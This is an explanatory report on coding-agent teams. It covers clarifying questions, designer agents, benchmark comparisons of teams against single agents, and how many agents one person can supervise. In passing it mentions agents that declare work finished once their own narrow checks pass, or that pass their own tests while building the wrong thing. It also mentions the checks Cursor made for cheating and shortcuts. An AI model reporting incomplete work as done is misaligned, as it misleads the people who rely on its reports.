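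When a request is incomplete, answers to clarifying questions can restore much of an agent's lost performance. In *Asking What Matters*, removing information from issues cut the coding agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. On a related set of 500 issues, the agent solved 36.8% when given answers to CLARITI's questions, which was 88% of its success rate with complete descriptions.

*Ambig-SWE* reports similar results. Requiring agents to ask questions about shortened issues raised success by up to 74% compared with agents that couldn't ask. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the complete issues, while Llama reached 54% of its own. But most of the models rarely asked questions when they weren't required to. The simulated user also knew which files needed editing, which the original issue didn't always say, so part of the improvement may have come from this extra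 information.

An agent also has to use the answer. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes got a file's location from the user, then searched the code for it anyway. It did slightly worse on issues where it had asked for file locations than on issues where it hadn't.

Newer models can do well when they are required to ask questions first. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) created 100 projects from jobs on the freelancing website Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent first questioned a simulated client, then had to build the software without further help. A separate copy of the agent answered questions about the requirements, to test whether the agent had understood them. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on these questions and delivered software that passed every test in 67% of the projects. Claude Opus 5 scored 84.0% and did so in 63%.

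Across the nine models in the study, those that understood the requirements better also built working software more often. This correlation doesn't show how much the questions helped, because a stronger model is likely to be better at both. Because the agents' instructions told them to clarify important details, the study also can't show whether these newer models would notice a gap halfway through a task, something the models in HiL-Bench did badly.

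The Upwork conversations also support asking early. On average, 69.2% of the requirements that clients added to their original request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came later, so a designer that allows questions only at the start would miss some requirements.

### How often do agents ask in practice?

Anthropic also studied how people used Claude Code in sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with about ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, where a turn is a stretch of work between messages from the user. More experienced users interrupted in about 9%. New users automatically approved all of Claude's actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used Claude Code 750 times. Anthropic thinks experienced users check less in advance and step in when they see a problem.

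Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. This suggests some awareness of difficulty, though Anthropic notes that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The table shows the most common reasons Claude stopped.

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops |
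|---|---|
| To offer the user a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Nearly half of the times Claude stopped, it was to offer the user a choice or clarify the request. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Some of those interruptions probably answered questions Claude should have asked.

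Claude classified the reasons, and all these figures come from interactive sessions with one company's product, where the user is often at the keyboard and can easily answer a question. A question is more disruptive when a team of agents works in the background and the person is doing something else.

Outside Claude Code, developers often decide in advance when a person will step in. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents in 26 fields, including finance and healthcare. Of 60 systems in use or on trial, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five. In interviews, developers said they set these limits to keep their systems reliable.

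This suggests that many agents in use at the time had much less freedom than the executors in Cursor's browser project. But the survey ended in October 2025, relied on developers' own accounts and reached many of them through the researchers' networks. Pan and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. A fixed limit also differs from asking for help, because the person steps in even when the agent has no doubts.

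*Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance*, a 2026 case study of Zafin's use of its own system, AIOS, gives figures for work closer to a coding team's. People intervened an average of 2.9 times per software request (median two), mostly to steer the work, clarify the request or review the results.

### Sending questions through the designer

In a team, executors can send their questions to the designer first. Suppose the executors on B, C and D all ask about late tasks. The designer can deal with the questions in four steps:

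1. It looks for an answer in the request, the repository and the maintainer's earlier replies.
2. It groups questions that depend on the same decision, so the maintainer sees one question about late tasks and not three.
3. It uses the ask-or-guess rule on whatever is left, and makes the cheap guesses itself.
4. It sends the remaining questions to the maintainer, with the options and an example, while work that doesn't depend on the answers continues.

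Executors can ask questions freely when they send them to the designer instead of a person. If asking the designer is equivalent to losing one minute, and a wrong guess would mean 60 minutes of rework, an executor should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is more than one in 60. The designer can then apply a stricter test before it interrupts a person. It also has information that an executor usually lacks about how many executors depend on the answer.

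Filtering questions can save a person a lot of time. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, 2026), limiting agents to one to three questions on customer-service tasks reduced the effort of answering by 36–73%, while the agents kept 86–94% of the score they achieved with unlimited questions. Checking each question against the user's earlier answers reduced the effort by another 13% with little loss. A designer could make the same check for its whole team, so that an executor doesn't ask something the maintainer has already told another executor.

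But a stricter filter also blocks some useful questions. *LHAW* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with different descriptions of the person it could ask. The agent scored 64.9% when the person was described as a supervisor. When the person was described as an executive whose time was more valuable, each question helped more, but the score fell to 56%.

Problems with the environment may need to go to someone else. An agent on a programmer's computer can mention a warning in its reply, and the programmer can deal with it. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about software development, Cursor found that long-running agents in the cloud had no such way to "complain". Cursor therefore interviews them regularly and shares their "confessions" with its infrastructure team. That helps the team fix recurring problems, but a blocked executor needs a way to reach someone immediately.

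The main risk of filtering is that the designer answers a question wrongly and the person never sees the question. Suppose the designer finds an old comment in the code about counting from the day a user finishes a task, and tells every executor to follow it. The server, the calendar and the integration test will all use the same wrong rule, so every test will pass. The executors will also have no reason to question the rule in their handoffs because, as far as they know, the designer has settled it.

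When the designer answers questions itself instead of asking the maintainer, its wrong answers can easily waste more time than it saves. Suppose executors send 20 questions, and the designer answers 17 itself and gets 10% of those wrong. If each interruption takes 10 minutes, the designer saves the maintainer 170 minutes. If each of the 1.7 wrong answers causes an hour of rework for one executor, the team loses 102 minutes. If four executors rely on each wrong answer, the team loses 408 minutes.

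A designer can reduce this risk by quoting the line that settles a question, either from the request or from an earlier reply. If it can't find one, its answer is a guess, and it should label it as one in the pull request so that the maintainer can correct it. This wouldn't catch the mistake about late tasks if the designer took the old comment as proof, but the maintainer would at least see which comment it relied on. The harness should send requests for permission straight to someone with the authority to approve them, because the designer can't grant a permission it doesn't have.

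## Does a team with a designer beat a single agent, and at what cost?

Agents in a team spend time and tokens writing handoffs, merging branches and waiting for each other. A single agent does none of this, so a team is worthwhile only if it produces better software or finishes sooner. Cognition and Cursor disagree about how often that happens.

### One writer or many small contexts?

Cognition argued in June 2025 that every edit involves small, unstated decisions, which parallel executors will sometimes make differently. No designer can list them all in advance. A single agent is more likely to stay consistent because its earlier choices are in its context. In April 2026, Yan narrowed this position, saying that several agents can usefully work on one task if only one of them edits the code while the others search the repository, review changes or give advice. He still sees little real use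 of groups in which many agents write at once. Cognition's own manager and child agents are a partial exception, since they divide the writing.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for using one agent. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything in the single agent's context, and $M$ the messages that a team would pass on instead. If $M$ is only a summary of $C$, it can't contain more information about the answer than $C$ does:

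$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M).$$

Here $I(Y;C)$ measures how much knowing $C$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$. A handoff can leave out a fact the designer needs, but it can't add one that wasn't in the context. An ideal single agent would therefore do at least as well as the team. In the paper's experiments, single agents did better than teams when both had the same number of reasoning tokens, but the tasks were questions that require combining several facts, not coding tasks.

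The inequality assumes that the agent makes full use of everything in its context, but Cursor argues that real agents don't. According to Lin, a single agent on a large task has to keep track of the overall goal, its place in the plan and the details of the current piece at the same time. It either concentrates on the piece and drifts away from the goal, or remembers the goal and does the piece badly. Dividing the two jobs between a designer and executors avoids this trade-off. The inequality also doesn't apply if the executors read files that the single agent never opens, because their messages contain information that isn't in $C$.

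Whether a team with a designer beats a single agent depends on how much real agents lose from a crowded context compared with how much they lose from incomplete handoffs and conflicting decisions, and this has to be measured.

### CAID against a single agent

Geng and Neubig compared CAID, their system with one manager and several engineers, with a single agent built on the same software on two benchmarks. In PaperBench, agents write code to reproduce a research paper, and a judging model grades it. In Commit0-Lite, they write 16 Python libraries, which are graded by the libraries' tests. CAID had two engineers on PaperBench and four on Commit0-Lite. The last two columns show the team's cost and running time as multiples of the single agent's.

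| Benchmark and model | Single agent | CAID | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2% | 63.3% | 2.8× | 1.2× |
| PaperBench, GLM 4.7 | 38.0% | 45.4% | 1.7× | 1.2× |
| PaperBench, MiniMax 2.5 | 10.4% | 36.7% | 2.4× | 1.2× |
| Commit0-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1% | 59.1% | 4.3× | 2.3× |
| Commit0-Lite, GLM 4.7 | 42.8% | 46.5% | 2.9× | 1.6× |
| Commit0-Lite, MiniMax 2.5 | 42.3% | 57.0% | 2.8× | 2.5× |

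The team scored higher than the single agent in all six comparisons, but it also cost more and took longer each time. (For Claude on PaperBench, the team appears to have cost 2.0 times as much, not 2.8, based on the costs listed for each paper.) The manager's planning and one-at-a-time merging limited how much time parallel work could save.

The paper's summary gives gains of 26.7 and 14.3 percentage points, but only MiniMax's results come close to those figures. MiniMax's single agent scored zero on 13 of the 20 papers in PaperBench, so a large part of the team's gain there comes from earning some credit on those papers. The appendix lists MiniMax's average gain on PaperBench as 0.8 points, apparently because it mixes scores written as fractions with scores written as percentages. With Claude, the strongest of the three models, the team gained about six points on each benchmark, and on PaperBench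 it did better than the single agent on 13 papers and worse on seven. Weaker models don't always gain much. GLM started level with MiniMax on Commit0-Lite but gained only 3.7 points.

The budgets weren't equal, although the paper describes them that way. The single agent could take 100 steps. CAID's manager could take 50 and each engineer 80, for a total of 210 steps with two engineers and 370 with four. With Claude, the team averaged 168 steps per paper, compared with 67 for the single agent, and 313 per library, compared with 85.

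Geng and Neubig tested whether more steps would help the single agent by raising its limit to 200. This made little difference, and the score fell for Claude on PaperBench and for MiniMax on Commit0-Lite. That is some evidence that the team's advantage isn't only a matter of budget. But on PaperBench, Claude was already stopping well before its old limit on average, so a higher limit wouldn't by itself make it work longer. A fairer test would make the single agent keep working.

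Another of their experiments shows that some of the gain depends on keeping the engineers' files in separate worktrees, and not only on taking extra steps. When the engineers shared one folder and were told to stay out of each other's files, the team used slightly more steps than it did with separate worktrees, but scored 55.5% on PaperBench, below the single agent, and 56.1% on Commit0-Lite.

Adding engineers helped only up to a point. On Commit0-Lite, four engineers did better than two, but eight did worse than four and cost more. On PaperBench, adding engineers beyond two steadily raised the cost for almost no gain. Geng and Neubig say the useful number is limited by how many parts of the task are independent and how many engineers the manager can keep track of.

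They also recommend starting with a team instead of trying a single agent first, because the fallback costs almost as much as both runs together. That depends on how often the single agent succeeds. If it costs $S$, the team costs $T$, and the single agent finishes a share $q$ of the jobs, trying it first costs $S + (1-q)T$ on average. This is cheaper than always using the team when

$$q > \frac{S}{T}.$$

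For Claude on Commit0-Lite, $S/T$ is 1.9/8.1, or about 23%. The single agent passed every test on three of the 16 libraries, or 19%, so starting with the team was slightly cheaper. Trying the single agent first would be cheaper with easier jobs or a better model. That approach also requires tests that show whether the single agent has finished.

### Teams on other kinds of task

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google, made the budgets more equal in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They gave every arrangement the same maximum total number of steps, so each team member had fewer than an agent working alone. They tested a single agent and four kinds of team on six benchmarks with up to nine models. The table shows average success for the single agent and for the team with a central designer.

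| Task | Single agent | Team with a designer |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | 62.1% |
| Fixing GitHub issues | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% |

The transcripts show why teams did best at analysing companies and worst in Minecraft. To analyse a company, one agent could study news and regulation, another official filings and a third operations, and the designer then combined their findings. A single agent had to do these one after another and ran out of steps before it got far. In Minecraft, making a wall takes three steps: looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting. The team had one agent look up the recipe, another check an inventory that every agent could already see and a third do the crafting, and it used most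 of its budget on messages.

The coding results are less informative than they look because each model attempted only 20 GitHub issues in each arrangement. A single issue changes a model's score by five points, and the average difference was 1.6. The issues also usually need only a few changed lines in one place, so there is little work to divide. It's safer to conclude that teams didn't help with small fixes than that they did harm. The designer still seems to matter once there is a team. When agents worked without any contact and the system simply joined their answers together, they fixed only 44.4% of the issues.

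Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Their statistical model correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87% of held-out cases, but it explained only 37% of the variation in scores. CAID's results with Claude don't fit this rule, since the team improved on single-agent scores of 53% and 57%. However, those scores include partial credit and CAID's budget was larger, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. The general idea that a team adds less when a single agent already does well is more believable than the exact threshold.

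Kim and colleagues classify team failures using MAST, a list of 14 failure types that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. The types fall into three groups. In the to-do application, a specification failure would be an assignment that doesn't give the rule for late tasks. Misalignment between agents would be two executors choosing different rules. A verification failure would be a designer accepting the result without testing it. A single agent can also misread a request or skip its tests, so only misalignment comes from using a team. The list can help diagnose a team's failures, but it can't show whether a single agent would have done better.

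### Equal time and equal cost

Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) make the most direct recent comparison in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* They used Codex on tasks that take much longer than fixing an issue. In NL2Repo, the agent builds a Python library from a written specification. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds an entire program and can run the original but can't see its source code. Hidden tests score the result.

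The single agent had no subagents. In the team, a main agent decided how to divide the work and could start any number of subagents, with up to 20 running at once. The researchers drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark. Each run ended when the agent declared that it was finished, or after four hours. The table shows the average share of hidden tests passed and the average cost per task.

| Benchmark and model | Single agent | Team | Single agent's cost | Team's cost |
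|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | $3.02 | $11.56 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 | $5.52 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 | $14.30 |

The team was ahead each time, by between 1.2 and 4.7 points, for roughly three to four times the cost. Some of this could be chance. Two runs of the same arrangement on the same task differed by about seven points on average, and one program accounts for more than half of the gain with GPT-6.1 Sol. (The costs for the two newer models use GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, so they really compare token use.)

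At equal cost, the single agent did as well as the team or better. After each had spent $3 on a ProgramBench task, the single GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 67.6% of the tests and the team passed none, because the team's main agent hadn't yet written the file that joined the modules into a working program. The team didn't save much time either. It was about seven minutes faster on NL2Repo but took as long as the single agent on ProgramBench.

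The team gained more on difficult programs. Lyu and colleagues examined 16 of them to find out why, and noticed that single agents often stopped as soon as one of their own checks passed. While rebuilding a database tool called skeema, for example, the single agent never connected its version to a database. So they tried instructing the single agent to run all the original program's commands, record the results and check each one before finishing.

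| Model | Single agent | Gain from a team | Extra cost of the team | Gain from the instruction | Extra cost of the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | +8.8 | +275% | +6.7 | +50% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | +6.0 | +291% | +0.8 | +5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | +2.8 | +176% | −1.5 | −9% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction achieved about three quarters of the team's average gain for much less money. Most of that gain came from a few programs, and the median gain was only 1.3 points. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the single agent already worked for over an hour before stopping, and neither the instruction nor the team added much. This suggests that a team helps partly by checking more, which newer models increasingly do without help. It also explains why a higher step limit did so little for the single agent in the CAID study, since an agent that has declared its work finished won't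 use the extra steps.

Other evidence on whether teams help more on hard tasks is mixed. With Claude Opus 5.5 on ten ProgramBench tasks, the team again gained mostly on the hard ones, reaching 95.5% against the single agent's 90.7% at 3.1 times the cost. On NL2Repo, the gain was no larger on hard tasks, perhaps because the agents had no original program to check against. Lyu and colleagues also cite Samway and colleagues, who ran their own agent team on all 200 ProgramBench tasks and found the largest gains on easy ones.

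The Codex results may understate what a team can do because the subagents all edited the same folder. CAID's team did clearly worse when its engineers shared a folder.

### Does a fresh context explain the gain?

Lin's explanation predicts that a single agent will improve if it can clear its context. Lyu and colleagues tested this on three hard programs, each with two models. They let a single agent work for 8 to 12 hours, until its progress had slowed. Then one copy continued from its code in the old conversation, while another continued from the same code but started with an empty conversation every three hours.

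The fresh sessions made faster progress in the first hour in all six comparisons. In five of them, the resumed session had caught up by the end. In the sixth, the resumed session spent its first hour checking syntax highlighting, the only unfinished item in its notes, and after six hours it still passed the same tests as before. A whole team started from the same code improved the program sooner, but at equal cost it did no better than the fresh single sessions.

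This supports Lin's view that a crowded context holds agents back, but it weakens the case for a team, because clearing the conversation is much simpler than coordinating 20 agents. But on delta, a program for displaying differences between files, the GPT-5.6 Sol team ended 16 points ahead of a single agent, and fresh sessions didn't close the gap. The single agent had written all 7,728 lines in one file, while the team, which had been told to divide the program into modules, had written 22 files. When the researchers gave a single agent the same instruction, it made up at most a quarter of the team's lead after four hours. This comparison covers one program, with one run per arrangement, so it doesn't establish a general result.

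The same runs also give examples of the problems Yan warns about. A team building an interpreter for the Lua programming language gave each of nine standard libraries to a subagent, while the main agent wrote the core. Two of the libraries needed access to the core's record of which functions were running, but nobody was assigned to provide it. This caused 69 of the 76 test failures that the single agent avoided. On a compiler called solar, the main agent added a check that rejected any text string followed by a line break, a pattern found in every import line. It then ran 27 tests of its own, all on one-line programs, and missed the mistake. Across all the long runs, two of the 30 team runs ended with a program that wouldn't build, compared with none of the 38 single-agent runs.

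### Small contexts without parallel writing

A designer can keep contexts small without letting executors write at the same time. *BOAD* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested a designer that calls specialised helpers one at a time, for example to find the code responsible for a bug. Each helper receives a short description of the situation, works in its own context and returns a result.

They didn't choose the helpers by hand. A model proposed candidates, and the system tried different combinations on 12 GitHub issues. After each trial, a judging model decided whether each helper had been useful, even if the team failed. The system then had to choose between helpers that had done well so far and helpers it had barely tested. It ranked each one by

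$$\hat{\mu} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n}},$$

where $\hat{\mu}$ is the helper's average usefulness, $n$ is the number of times the system has tried it, and $t$ is the number of rounds so far. The second term is large for a rarely tested helper, so the system gives it a chance.

With the same small model in every role, the designer and its two best helpers fixed 53.2% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 49.8% for a single agent. On SWE-bench Live, a collection of newer issues, the team fixed 20.0% and the single agent 12.3%. The team used about as many tokens as the single agent on the first benchmark and 24% fewer on the second, and its longest contexts were shorter on both. This is the best evidence here that smaller contexts can help without using more tokens.

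But the result depended heavily on the choice of helpers. Helpers with human-designed roles, based on earlier systems, lowered the result on SWE-bench Verified to 47.4%. Improving only the single agent's prompt raised its score on SWE-bench Live to 16.3%, so about half of the gain on that benchmark didn't require helpers. Two helpers did better than one, three, four or five, but the differences were small, at most 19 of 300 issues, and Xu and colleagues compared team sizes on the same issues they used for the main result. When the team failed and the single agent succeeded, the designer had often accepted a helper's wrong answer without checking it.

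### Cursor's SQLite experiment

Whether a team is worth its cost also depends on how well its harness works and which models it uses. Cursor tested both with the SQLite task mentioned earlier, in which teams rebuild the database program in Rust. The agents had SQLite's 835-page manual, but not its source code, its tests, the program itself or internet access. Cursor graded the results on millions of database queries with known answers, and didn't tell the agents about these queries. After each run, people also checked the code for cheating and shortcuts.

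Cursor ran its old harness, from the browser project, and its new one with four combinations of models:

- GPT-5.5 as both planner and worker
- Grok 4.5 as both planner and worker
- Claude Opus 4.8 as planner, with Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker
- Claude Fable 5 as planner, with Composer 2.5 as worker

The new harness did better with every combination. After four hours, its teams passed 73% to 85% of the queries, and all of them later reached 100%. The old harness ranged from 11% to 77%.

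The Grok runs show how much effort a badly coordinated team can waste. The old harness made 68,000 commits in about two hours, roughly 70 times as many as the new one in the same period, but it ran into more than 70,000 merge conflicts and Cursor stopped the run. The new harness had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. In the old run, 1,173 agents edited the same file, causing 7,771 conflicts in it, while the file with the most conflicts in the new run had 47.

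The new harness also produced much shorter programs. With Fable 5 as planner, both harnesses eventually passed every query, but the old one wrote 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908. With Opus 4.8 as planner, the old harness wrote 19,013 lines and reached 97%, while the new one wrote 4,645 and reached 100%. A program can therefore pass every query and still be several times longer than necessary, which would make it harder to maintain.

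With the new harness, the cost ranged from $1,339 for the team with Opus as planner to $10,565 for the team that used GPT-5.5 throughout.

| Team | Planners | Workers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in both roles | $1,192 | $9,373 | $10,565 |
| Opus 4.8 plans, Composer 2.5 writes | $928 | $411 | $1,339 |

The planners cost almost the same, so nearly all the savings came from cheaper workers. Lin concludes that a large task needs a top model at only a few points, mainly when the planner divides the work and makes design decisions, and that a cheaper model can then follow detailed instructions. However, the price per token doesn't reliably predict the total cost. Fable 5 cost twice as much per token as Opus but planned so briefly that its planning bill was slightly lower. Its workers then used several times as many tokens, making the whole run considerably more expensive.

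Lyu and colleagues found that when GPT-5.6 Sol led subagents running the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna, the team scored about two points below a single Sol agent on both benchmarks. The team also cost slightly more on one benchmark and 70% more on the other. Cursor may have gotten better results because it had spent months improving how its planners write assignments, whereas the Codex agent had only a general instruction to delegate when useful, but nobody has tested both systems on the same task.

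The SQLite experiment can't show that a team beats a single agent, because it compares one team harness with another. Even the runs that used only GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.5 were teams, with many copies of one model. Cursor also ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 "on their own" to compare costs, but this probably also means one model in every role, since Lin describes the code from the Opus run as the swarm's output. Either way, Cursor graded those runs only informally and draws no conclusions about their quality. Cursor also sells the system it was testing, and Lin describes just one run for each combination of harness and models. The models may have seen SQLite's public source code in training, which would make the task easier than building a new database from a manual.

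### Large projects with a built-in check

Companies often point to a few very large projects as proof that teams work. Lyu and colleagues describe one in which 16 Claude agents working in parallel wrote a 100,000-line C compiler (a program that turns source code into a program a computer can run) that could build a working Linux kernel. In another, a team of agents ported Bun, a program for running JavaScript, reportedly in 11 days with one engineer supervising.

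These projects show that many agents can produce a large working program together. But Yan points out that Cursor's browser and the C compiler both had a simple goal that software could verify, which most real projects lack. The compiler team could compile any piece of C code with GCC, an established compiler, and compare the results. A port starts from a working program, whose behaviour shows what the new version should do. The SQLite teams had no reference program, but the manual specified most of what to build. In all these cases, someone had already made the decisions that Yan expects parallel agents to disagree about.

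Neither project included a comparison with one agent doing the same job alone, so they don't show how much the extra agents contributed. Writing 100,000 lines would presumably have taken much longer without parallel work, and for a company with a deadline, the time saved could be enough to justify the cost.

### Which projects suit a team?

A team is most likely to beat a single agent on a project that takes many hours, divides into loosely connected parts, and can be tested automatically as a whole. The financial analysis and the C compiler each had at least two of these features. It also helps if the project is too hard for one agent to finish well, because that leaves more to gain.

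A single agent is usually better for small fixes, for work where each step depends on the one before, and for parts that constantly share code or data. In CooperBench, for example, pairs of agents did much worse than one agent on overlapping features. The case for a single agent is also stronger when there are no integration tests, because a team makes more integration mistakes.

When a single agent isn't doing well enough, the user can try cheaper options before starting a team. They can tell the agent to check its work against something independent, restart it with an empty context when progress slows, or give it helpers that search and review but don't edit. With all of these, only one agent edits the code, as Yan recommends, and the user still gets much of the benefit that Lin attributes to a team.

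A single agent would probably be enough for the recurring-task feature in the to-do application. In the first example, it needed 95 minutes, while a team needed 55 plus the designer's time. If the single agent costs $5 and the team costs three times as much, the maintainer would pay an extra $10 to get the feature at most 40 minutes sooner, and would risk the pieces not fitting together. A team would make more sense if the maintainer wanted the application to exchange tasks with 12 calendar programs. Each connection could have its own files, published specification and tests, and the designer would need to settle only one shared interface before 12 executors started work.

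## How many agents can one person supervise?

If a designer assigned 12 executors to 12 calendar connections, the maintainer of the to-do application would have 12 sets of changes to review and probably some questions to answer. Whether one person can keep up depends mostly on how long each agent can work alone and how much attention it needs afterwards. Robotics researchers used those two quantities to estimate how many robots one person could supervise long before coding agents existed.

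### An estimate from robotics

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use the example of a simple robot that drives in whatever direction a person sets and stops when it reaches a tree or a rock. The robot's neglect time, $N$, is how long it keeps making acceptable progress without attention. The interaction time, $I$, is how long the person then needs to get it going again. They call the number of robots that one person can operate the fan-out:

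$$F = \frac{N + I}{I} = \frac{N}{I} + 1.$$

Suppose a coding agent works alone for 40 minutes, then needs a person to spend 10 minutes checking its work and giving it the next piece. Each agent takes up 10 minutes of a 50-minute cycle, so one person can run five agents. If questions and lost context double the person's time per agent to 20 minutes, the cycle grows to 60 minutes and the estimate falls to three.

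A higher fan-out isn't always better. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lets a person neglect it for longer, but the robot gets no more done. Conversely, if a faster model writes the same code in 4 minutes instead of 40, and each piece still takes 10 minutes of the person's attention, the fan-out drops from five to 1.4. The person can still handle at most six pieces an hour, no matter how many agents there are or how fast they work.

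### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the attention each agent needs as fixed, but it tends to grow with the number of agents. Olsen and Goodrich divide the interaction into four steps: choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and turning the plan into instructions. The first two get harder with more robots. They think the second step, which includes understanding a robot's situation again after working with another, probably most limits how many robots one person can run. In the coding example, if each additional agent added one minute to the attention every agent needs, the limit would fall from five agents to four.

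Software can help a person choose which robot to attend to next, but each method has a drawback. A fixed rotation takes no thought, but an urgent case may have to wait its turn. A screen that shows every robot lets the person choose well, but searching it takes time. Ranking the robots by need is quick, but a robot with a broken wheel would keep coming up first even though the person should abandon it. A coding agent that can't get into a locked folder could take up the person's attention in the same way.

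The formula also assumes that the person leaves each agent alone for exactly as long as it works usefully. An agent can pass its own tests while building the wrong thing, just as a robot can drive quickly towards its target and still be heading for a dead end. The person will discover this late if they trust the agent too much, but interrupting it early out of distrust shortens the neglect time.

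Finally, several agents may need attention at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added waiting times to a similar estimate for people supervising simulated drones. The predicted number of drones per person fell by up to 67%, mainly because of delays when operators lost track of the situation. Even when the system was highly automated and people dealt only with exceptions, these delays reduced the number by 36%. A 67% reduction would lower the estimate of five coding agents to fewer than two, and a 36% reduction would lower it to about three. The percentages may not apply to coding agents, which can usually wait more safely than drones.

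The formula doesn't account for mistakes. If a person approves a change while still thinking about the previous one, the review takes less time, so the estimate goes up.

### The queue in front of the reviewer

Five agents would keep the person in the example busy every minute, and the schedule works only if each agent takes exactly 40 minutes. When times vary, finished work has to wait. In the simplest queueing model, work arrives at random, one reviewer handles it in order, and the length of a review also varies randomly. If the reviewer is busy for a share $\rho$ of the time and a review takes $S$ minutes on average, the average wait before a review starts is

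$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \, S.$$

If a reviewer is busy 80% of the time, work waits an average of four times the review time, or 40 minutes if a review takes 10. At 95%, the average wait is 19 times the review time, or more than three hours. The busier reviewer completes only about 19% more work, but each piece waits almost five times as long.

This model suits a maintainer who receives pull requests from many people. The queue is shorter for someone supervising their own agents, because an agent waiting for a review doesn't produce more work to review. The table shows what happens when agents work for 40 minutes and need 10 minutes of attention on average, if both times vary randomly and switching between agents takes no time.

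| Agents | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait for attention | Pieces handled per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 5 minutes | 3.3 |
| 5 | 80% | 12 minutes | 4.8 |
| 8 | 97% | 33 minutes | 5.8 |

Going from five agents to eight adds one piece of work an hour and leaves the person almost no free time. A person can find their own limit by adding agents until the amount of finished work stops rising, one of the ways Olsen and Goodrich suggest measuring fan-out.

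Osmani argues that the bottleneck in software has moved from writing code to verifying it. Amdahl's law, a rule about parallel computing, shows why more agents can't remove that bottleneck. If a share $s$ of a job has to go through one person and $n$ agents divide the rest, the job gets faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/n},$$

which never exceeds $1/s$. In the example, 10 of every 50 minutes need the person, so $s$ is 0.2 and the limit is five. This is the same number as the fan-out, because both compare the total time with the person's share. Halving the review to 5 minutes would raise the limit to nine, while adding agents wouldn't change it. Osmani recommends teams of three to five agents, but his reasons are cost and focus, and he gives no measurements.

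### ParallelPilot: easier tracking, but no clear gain in control

In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied how people supervise parallel coding agents and whether a tool could help. They first interviewed 14 researchers and developers at Microsoft Research who regularly supervised such agents. Eight of them usually ran three sessions at once. The most sessions each person had run at once ranged from three to eight, except for one person who had delegated small, isolated issues to 20 cloud sessions.

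Most participants had started running parallel sessions to fill the time they spent waiting for an agent, but supervising the sessions soon took up that time. One developer with five or six sessions was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine or trying to redirect". Another returned to a session and couldn't remember what they had asked for. Participants most often missed errors and requests for clarification, the two signals that needed an immediate response. Some agents waited for an answer until somebody happened to look.

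The researchers then built ParallelPilot, which runs alongside ordinary coding agents. It proposes which tasks can run together and which should wait, keeps a summary of each session, and shows each agent as a card on one screen. A card turns yellow and blinks when its agent needs an answer. The person still starts each agent and talks to it directly, so there is no designer agent.

Sixteen developers tested ParallelPilot on two small applications, using it for one and GitHub Copilot without it for the other. The researchers varied the order. Each application had six tickets (descriptions of changes to make) and a 20-minute limit. Two of the tickets required changes to the same file, and another two had to be done one after the other.

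| Average result | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Managed to redirect agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |
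| Trusted the agents' output (1–7) | 4.50 | 4.69 |

With the tool, participants completed 63% more tickets per minute and 36% more tickets in total. The total may understate the benefit, because 14 of the 16 participants finished all six available tickets when using the tool. They also ran about one more agent at their busiest moment. The differences in the last three rows could easily be due to chance, though a study with 16 people could miss a small improvement.

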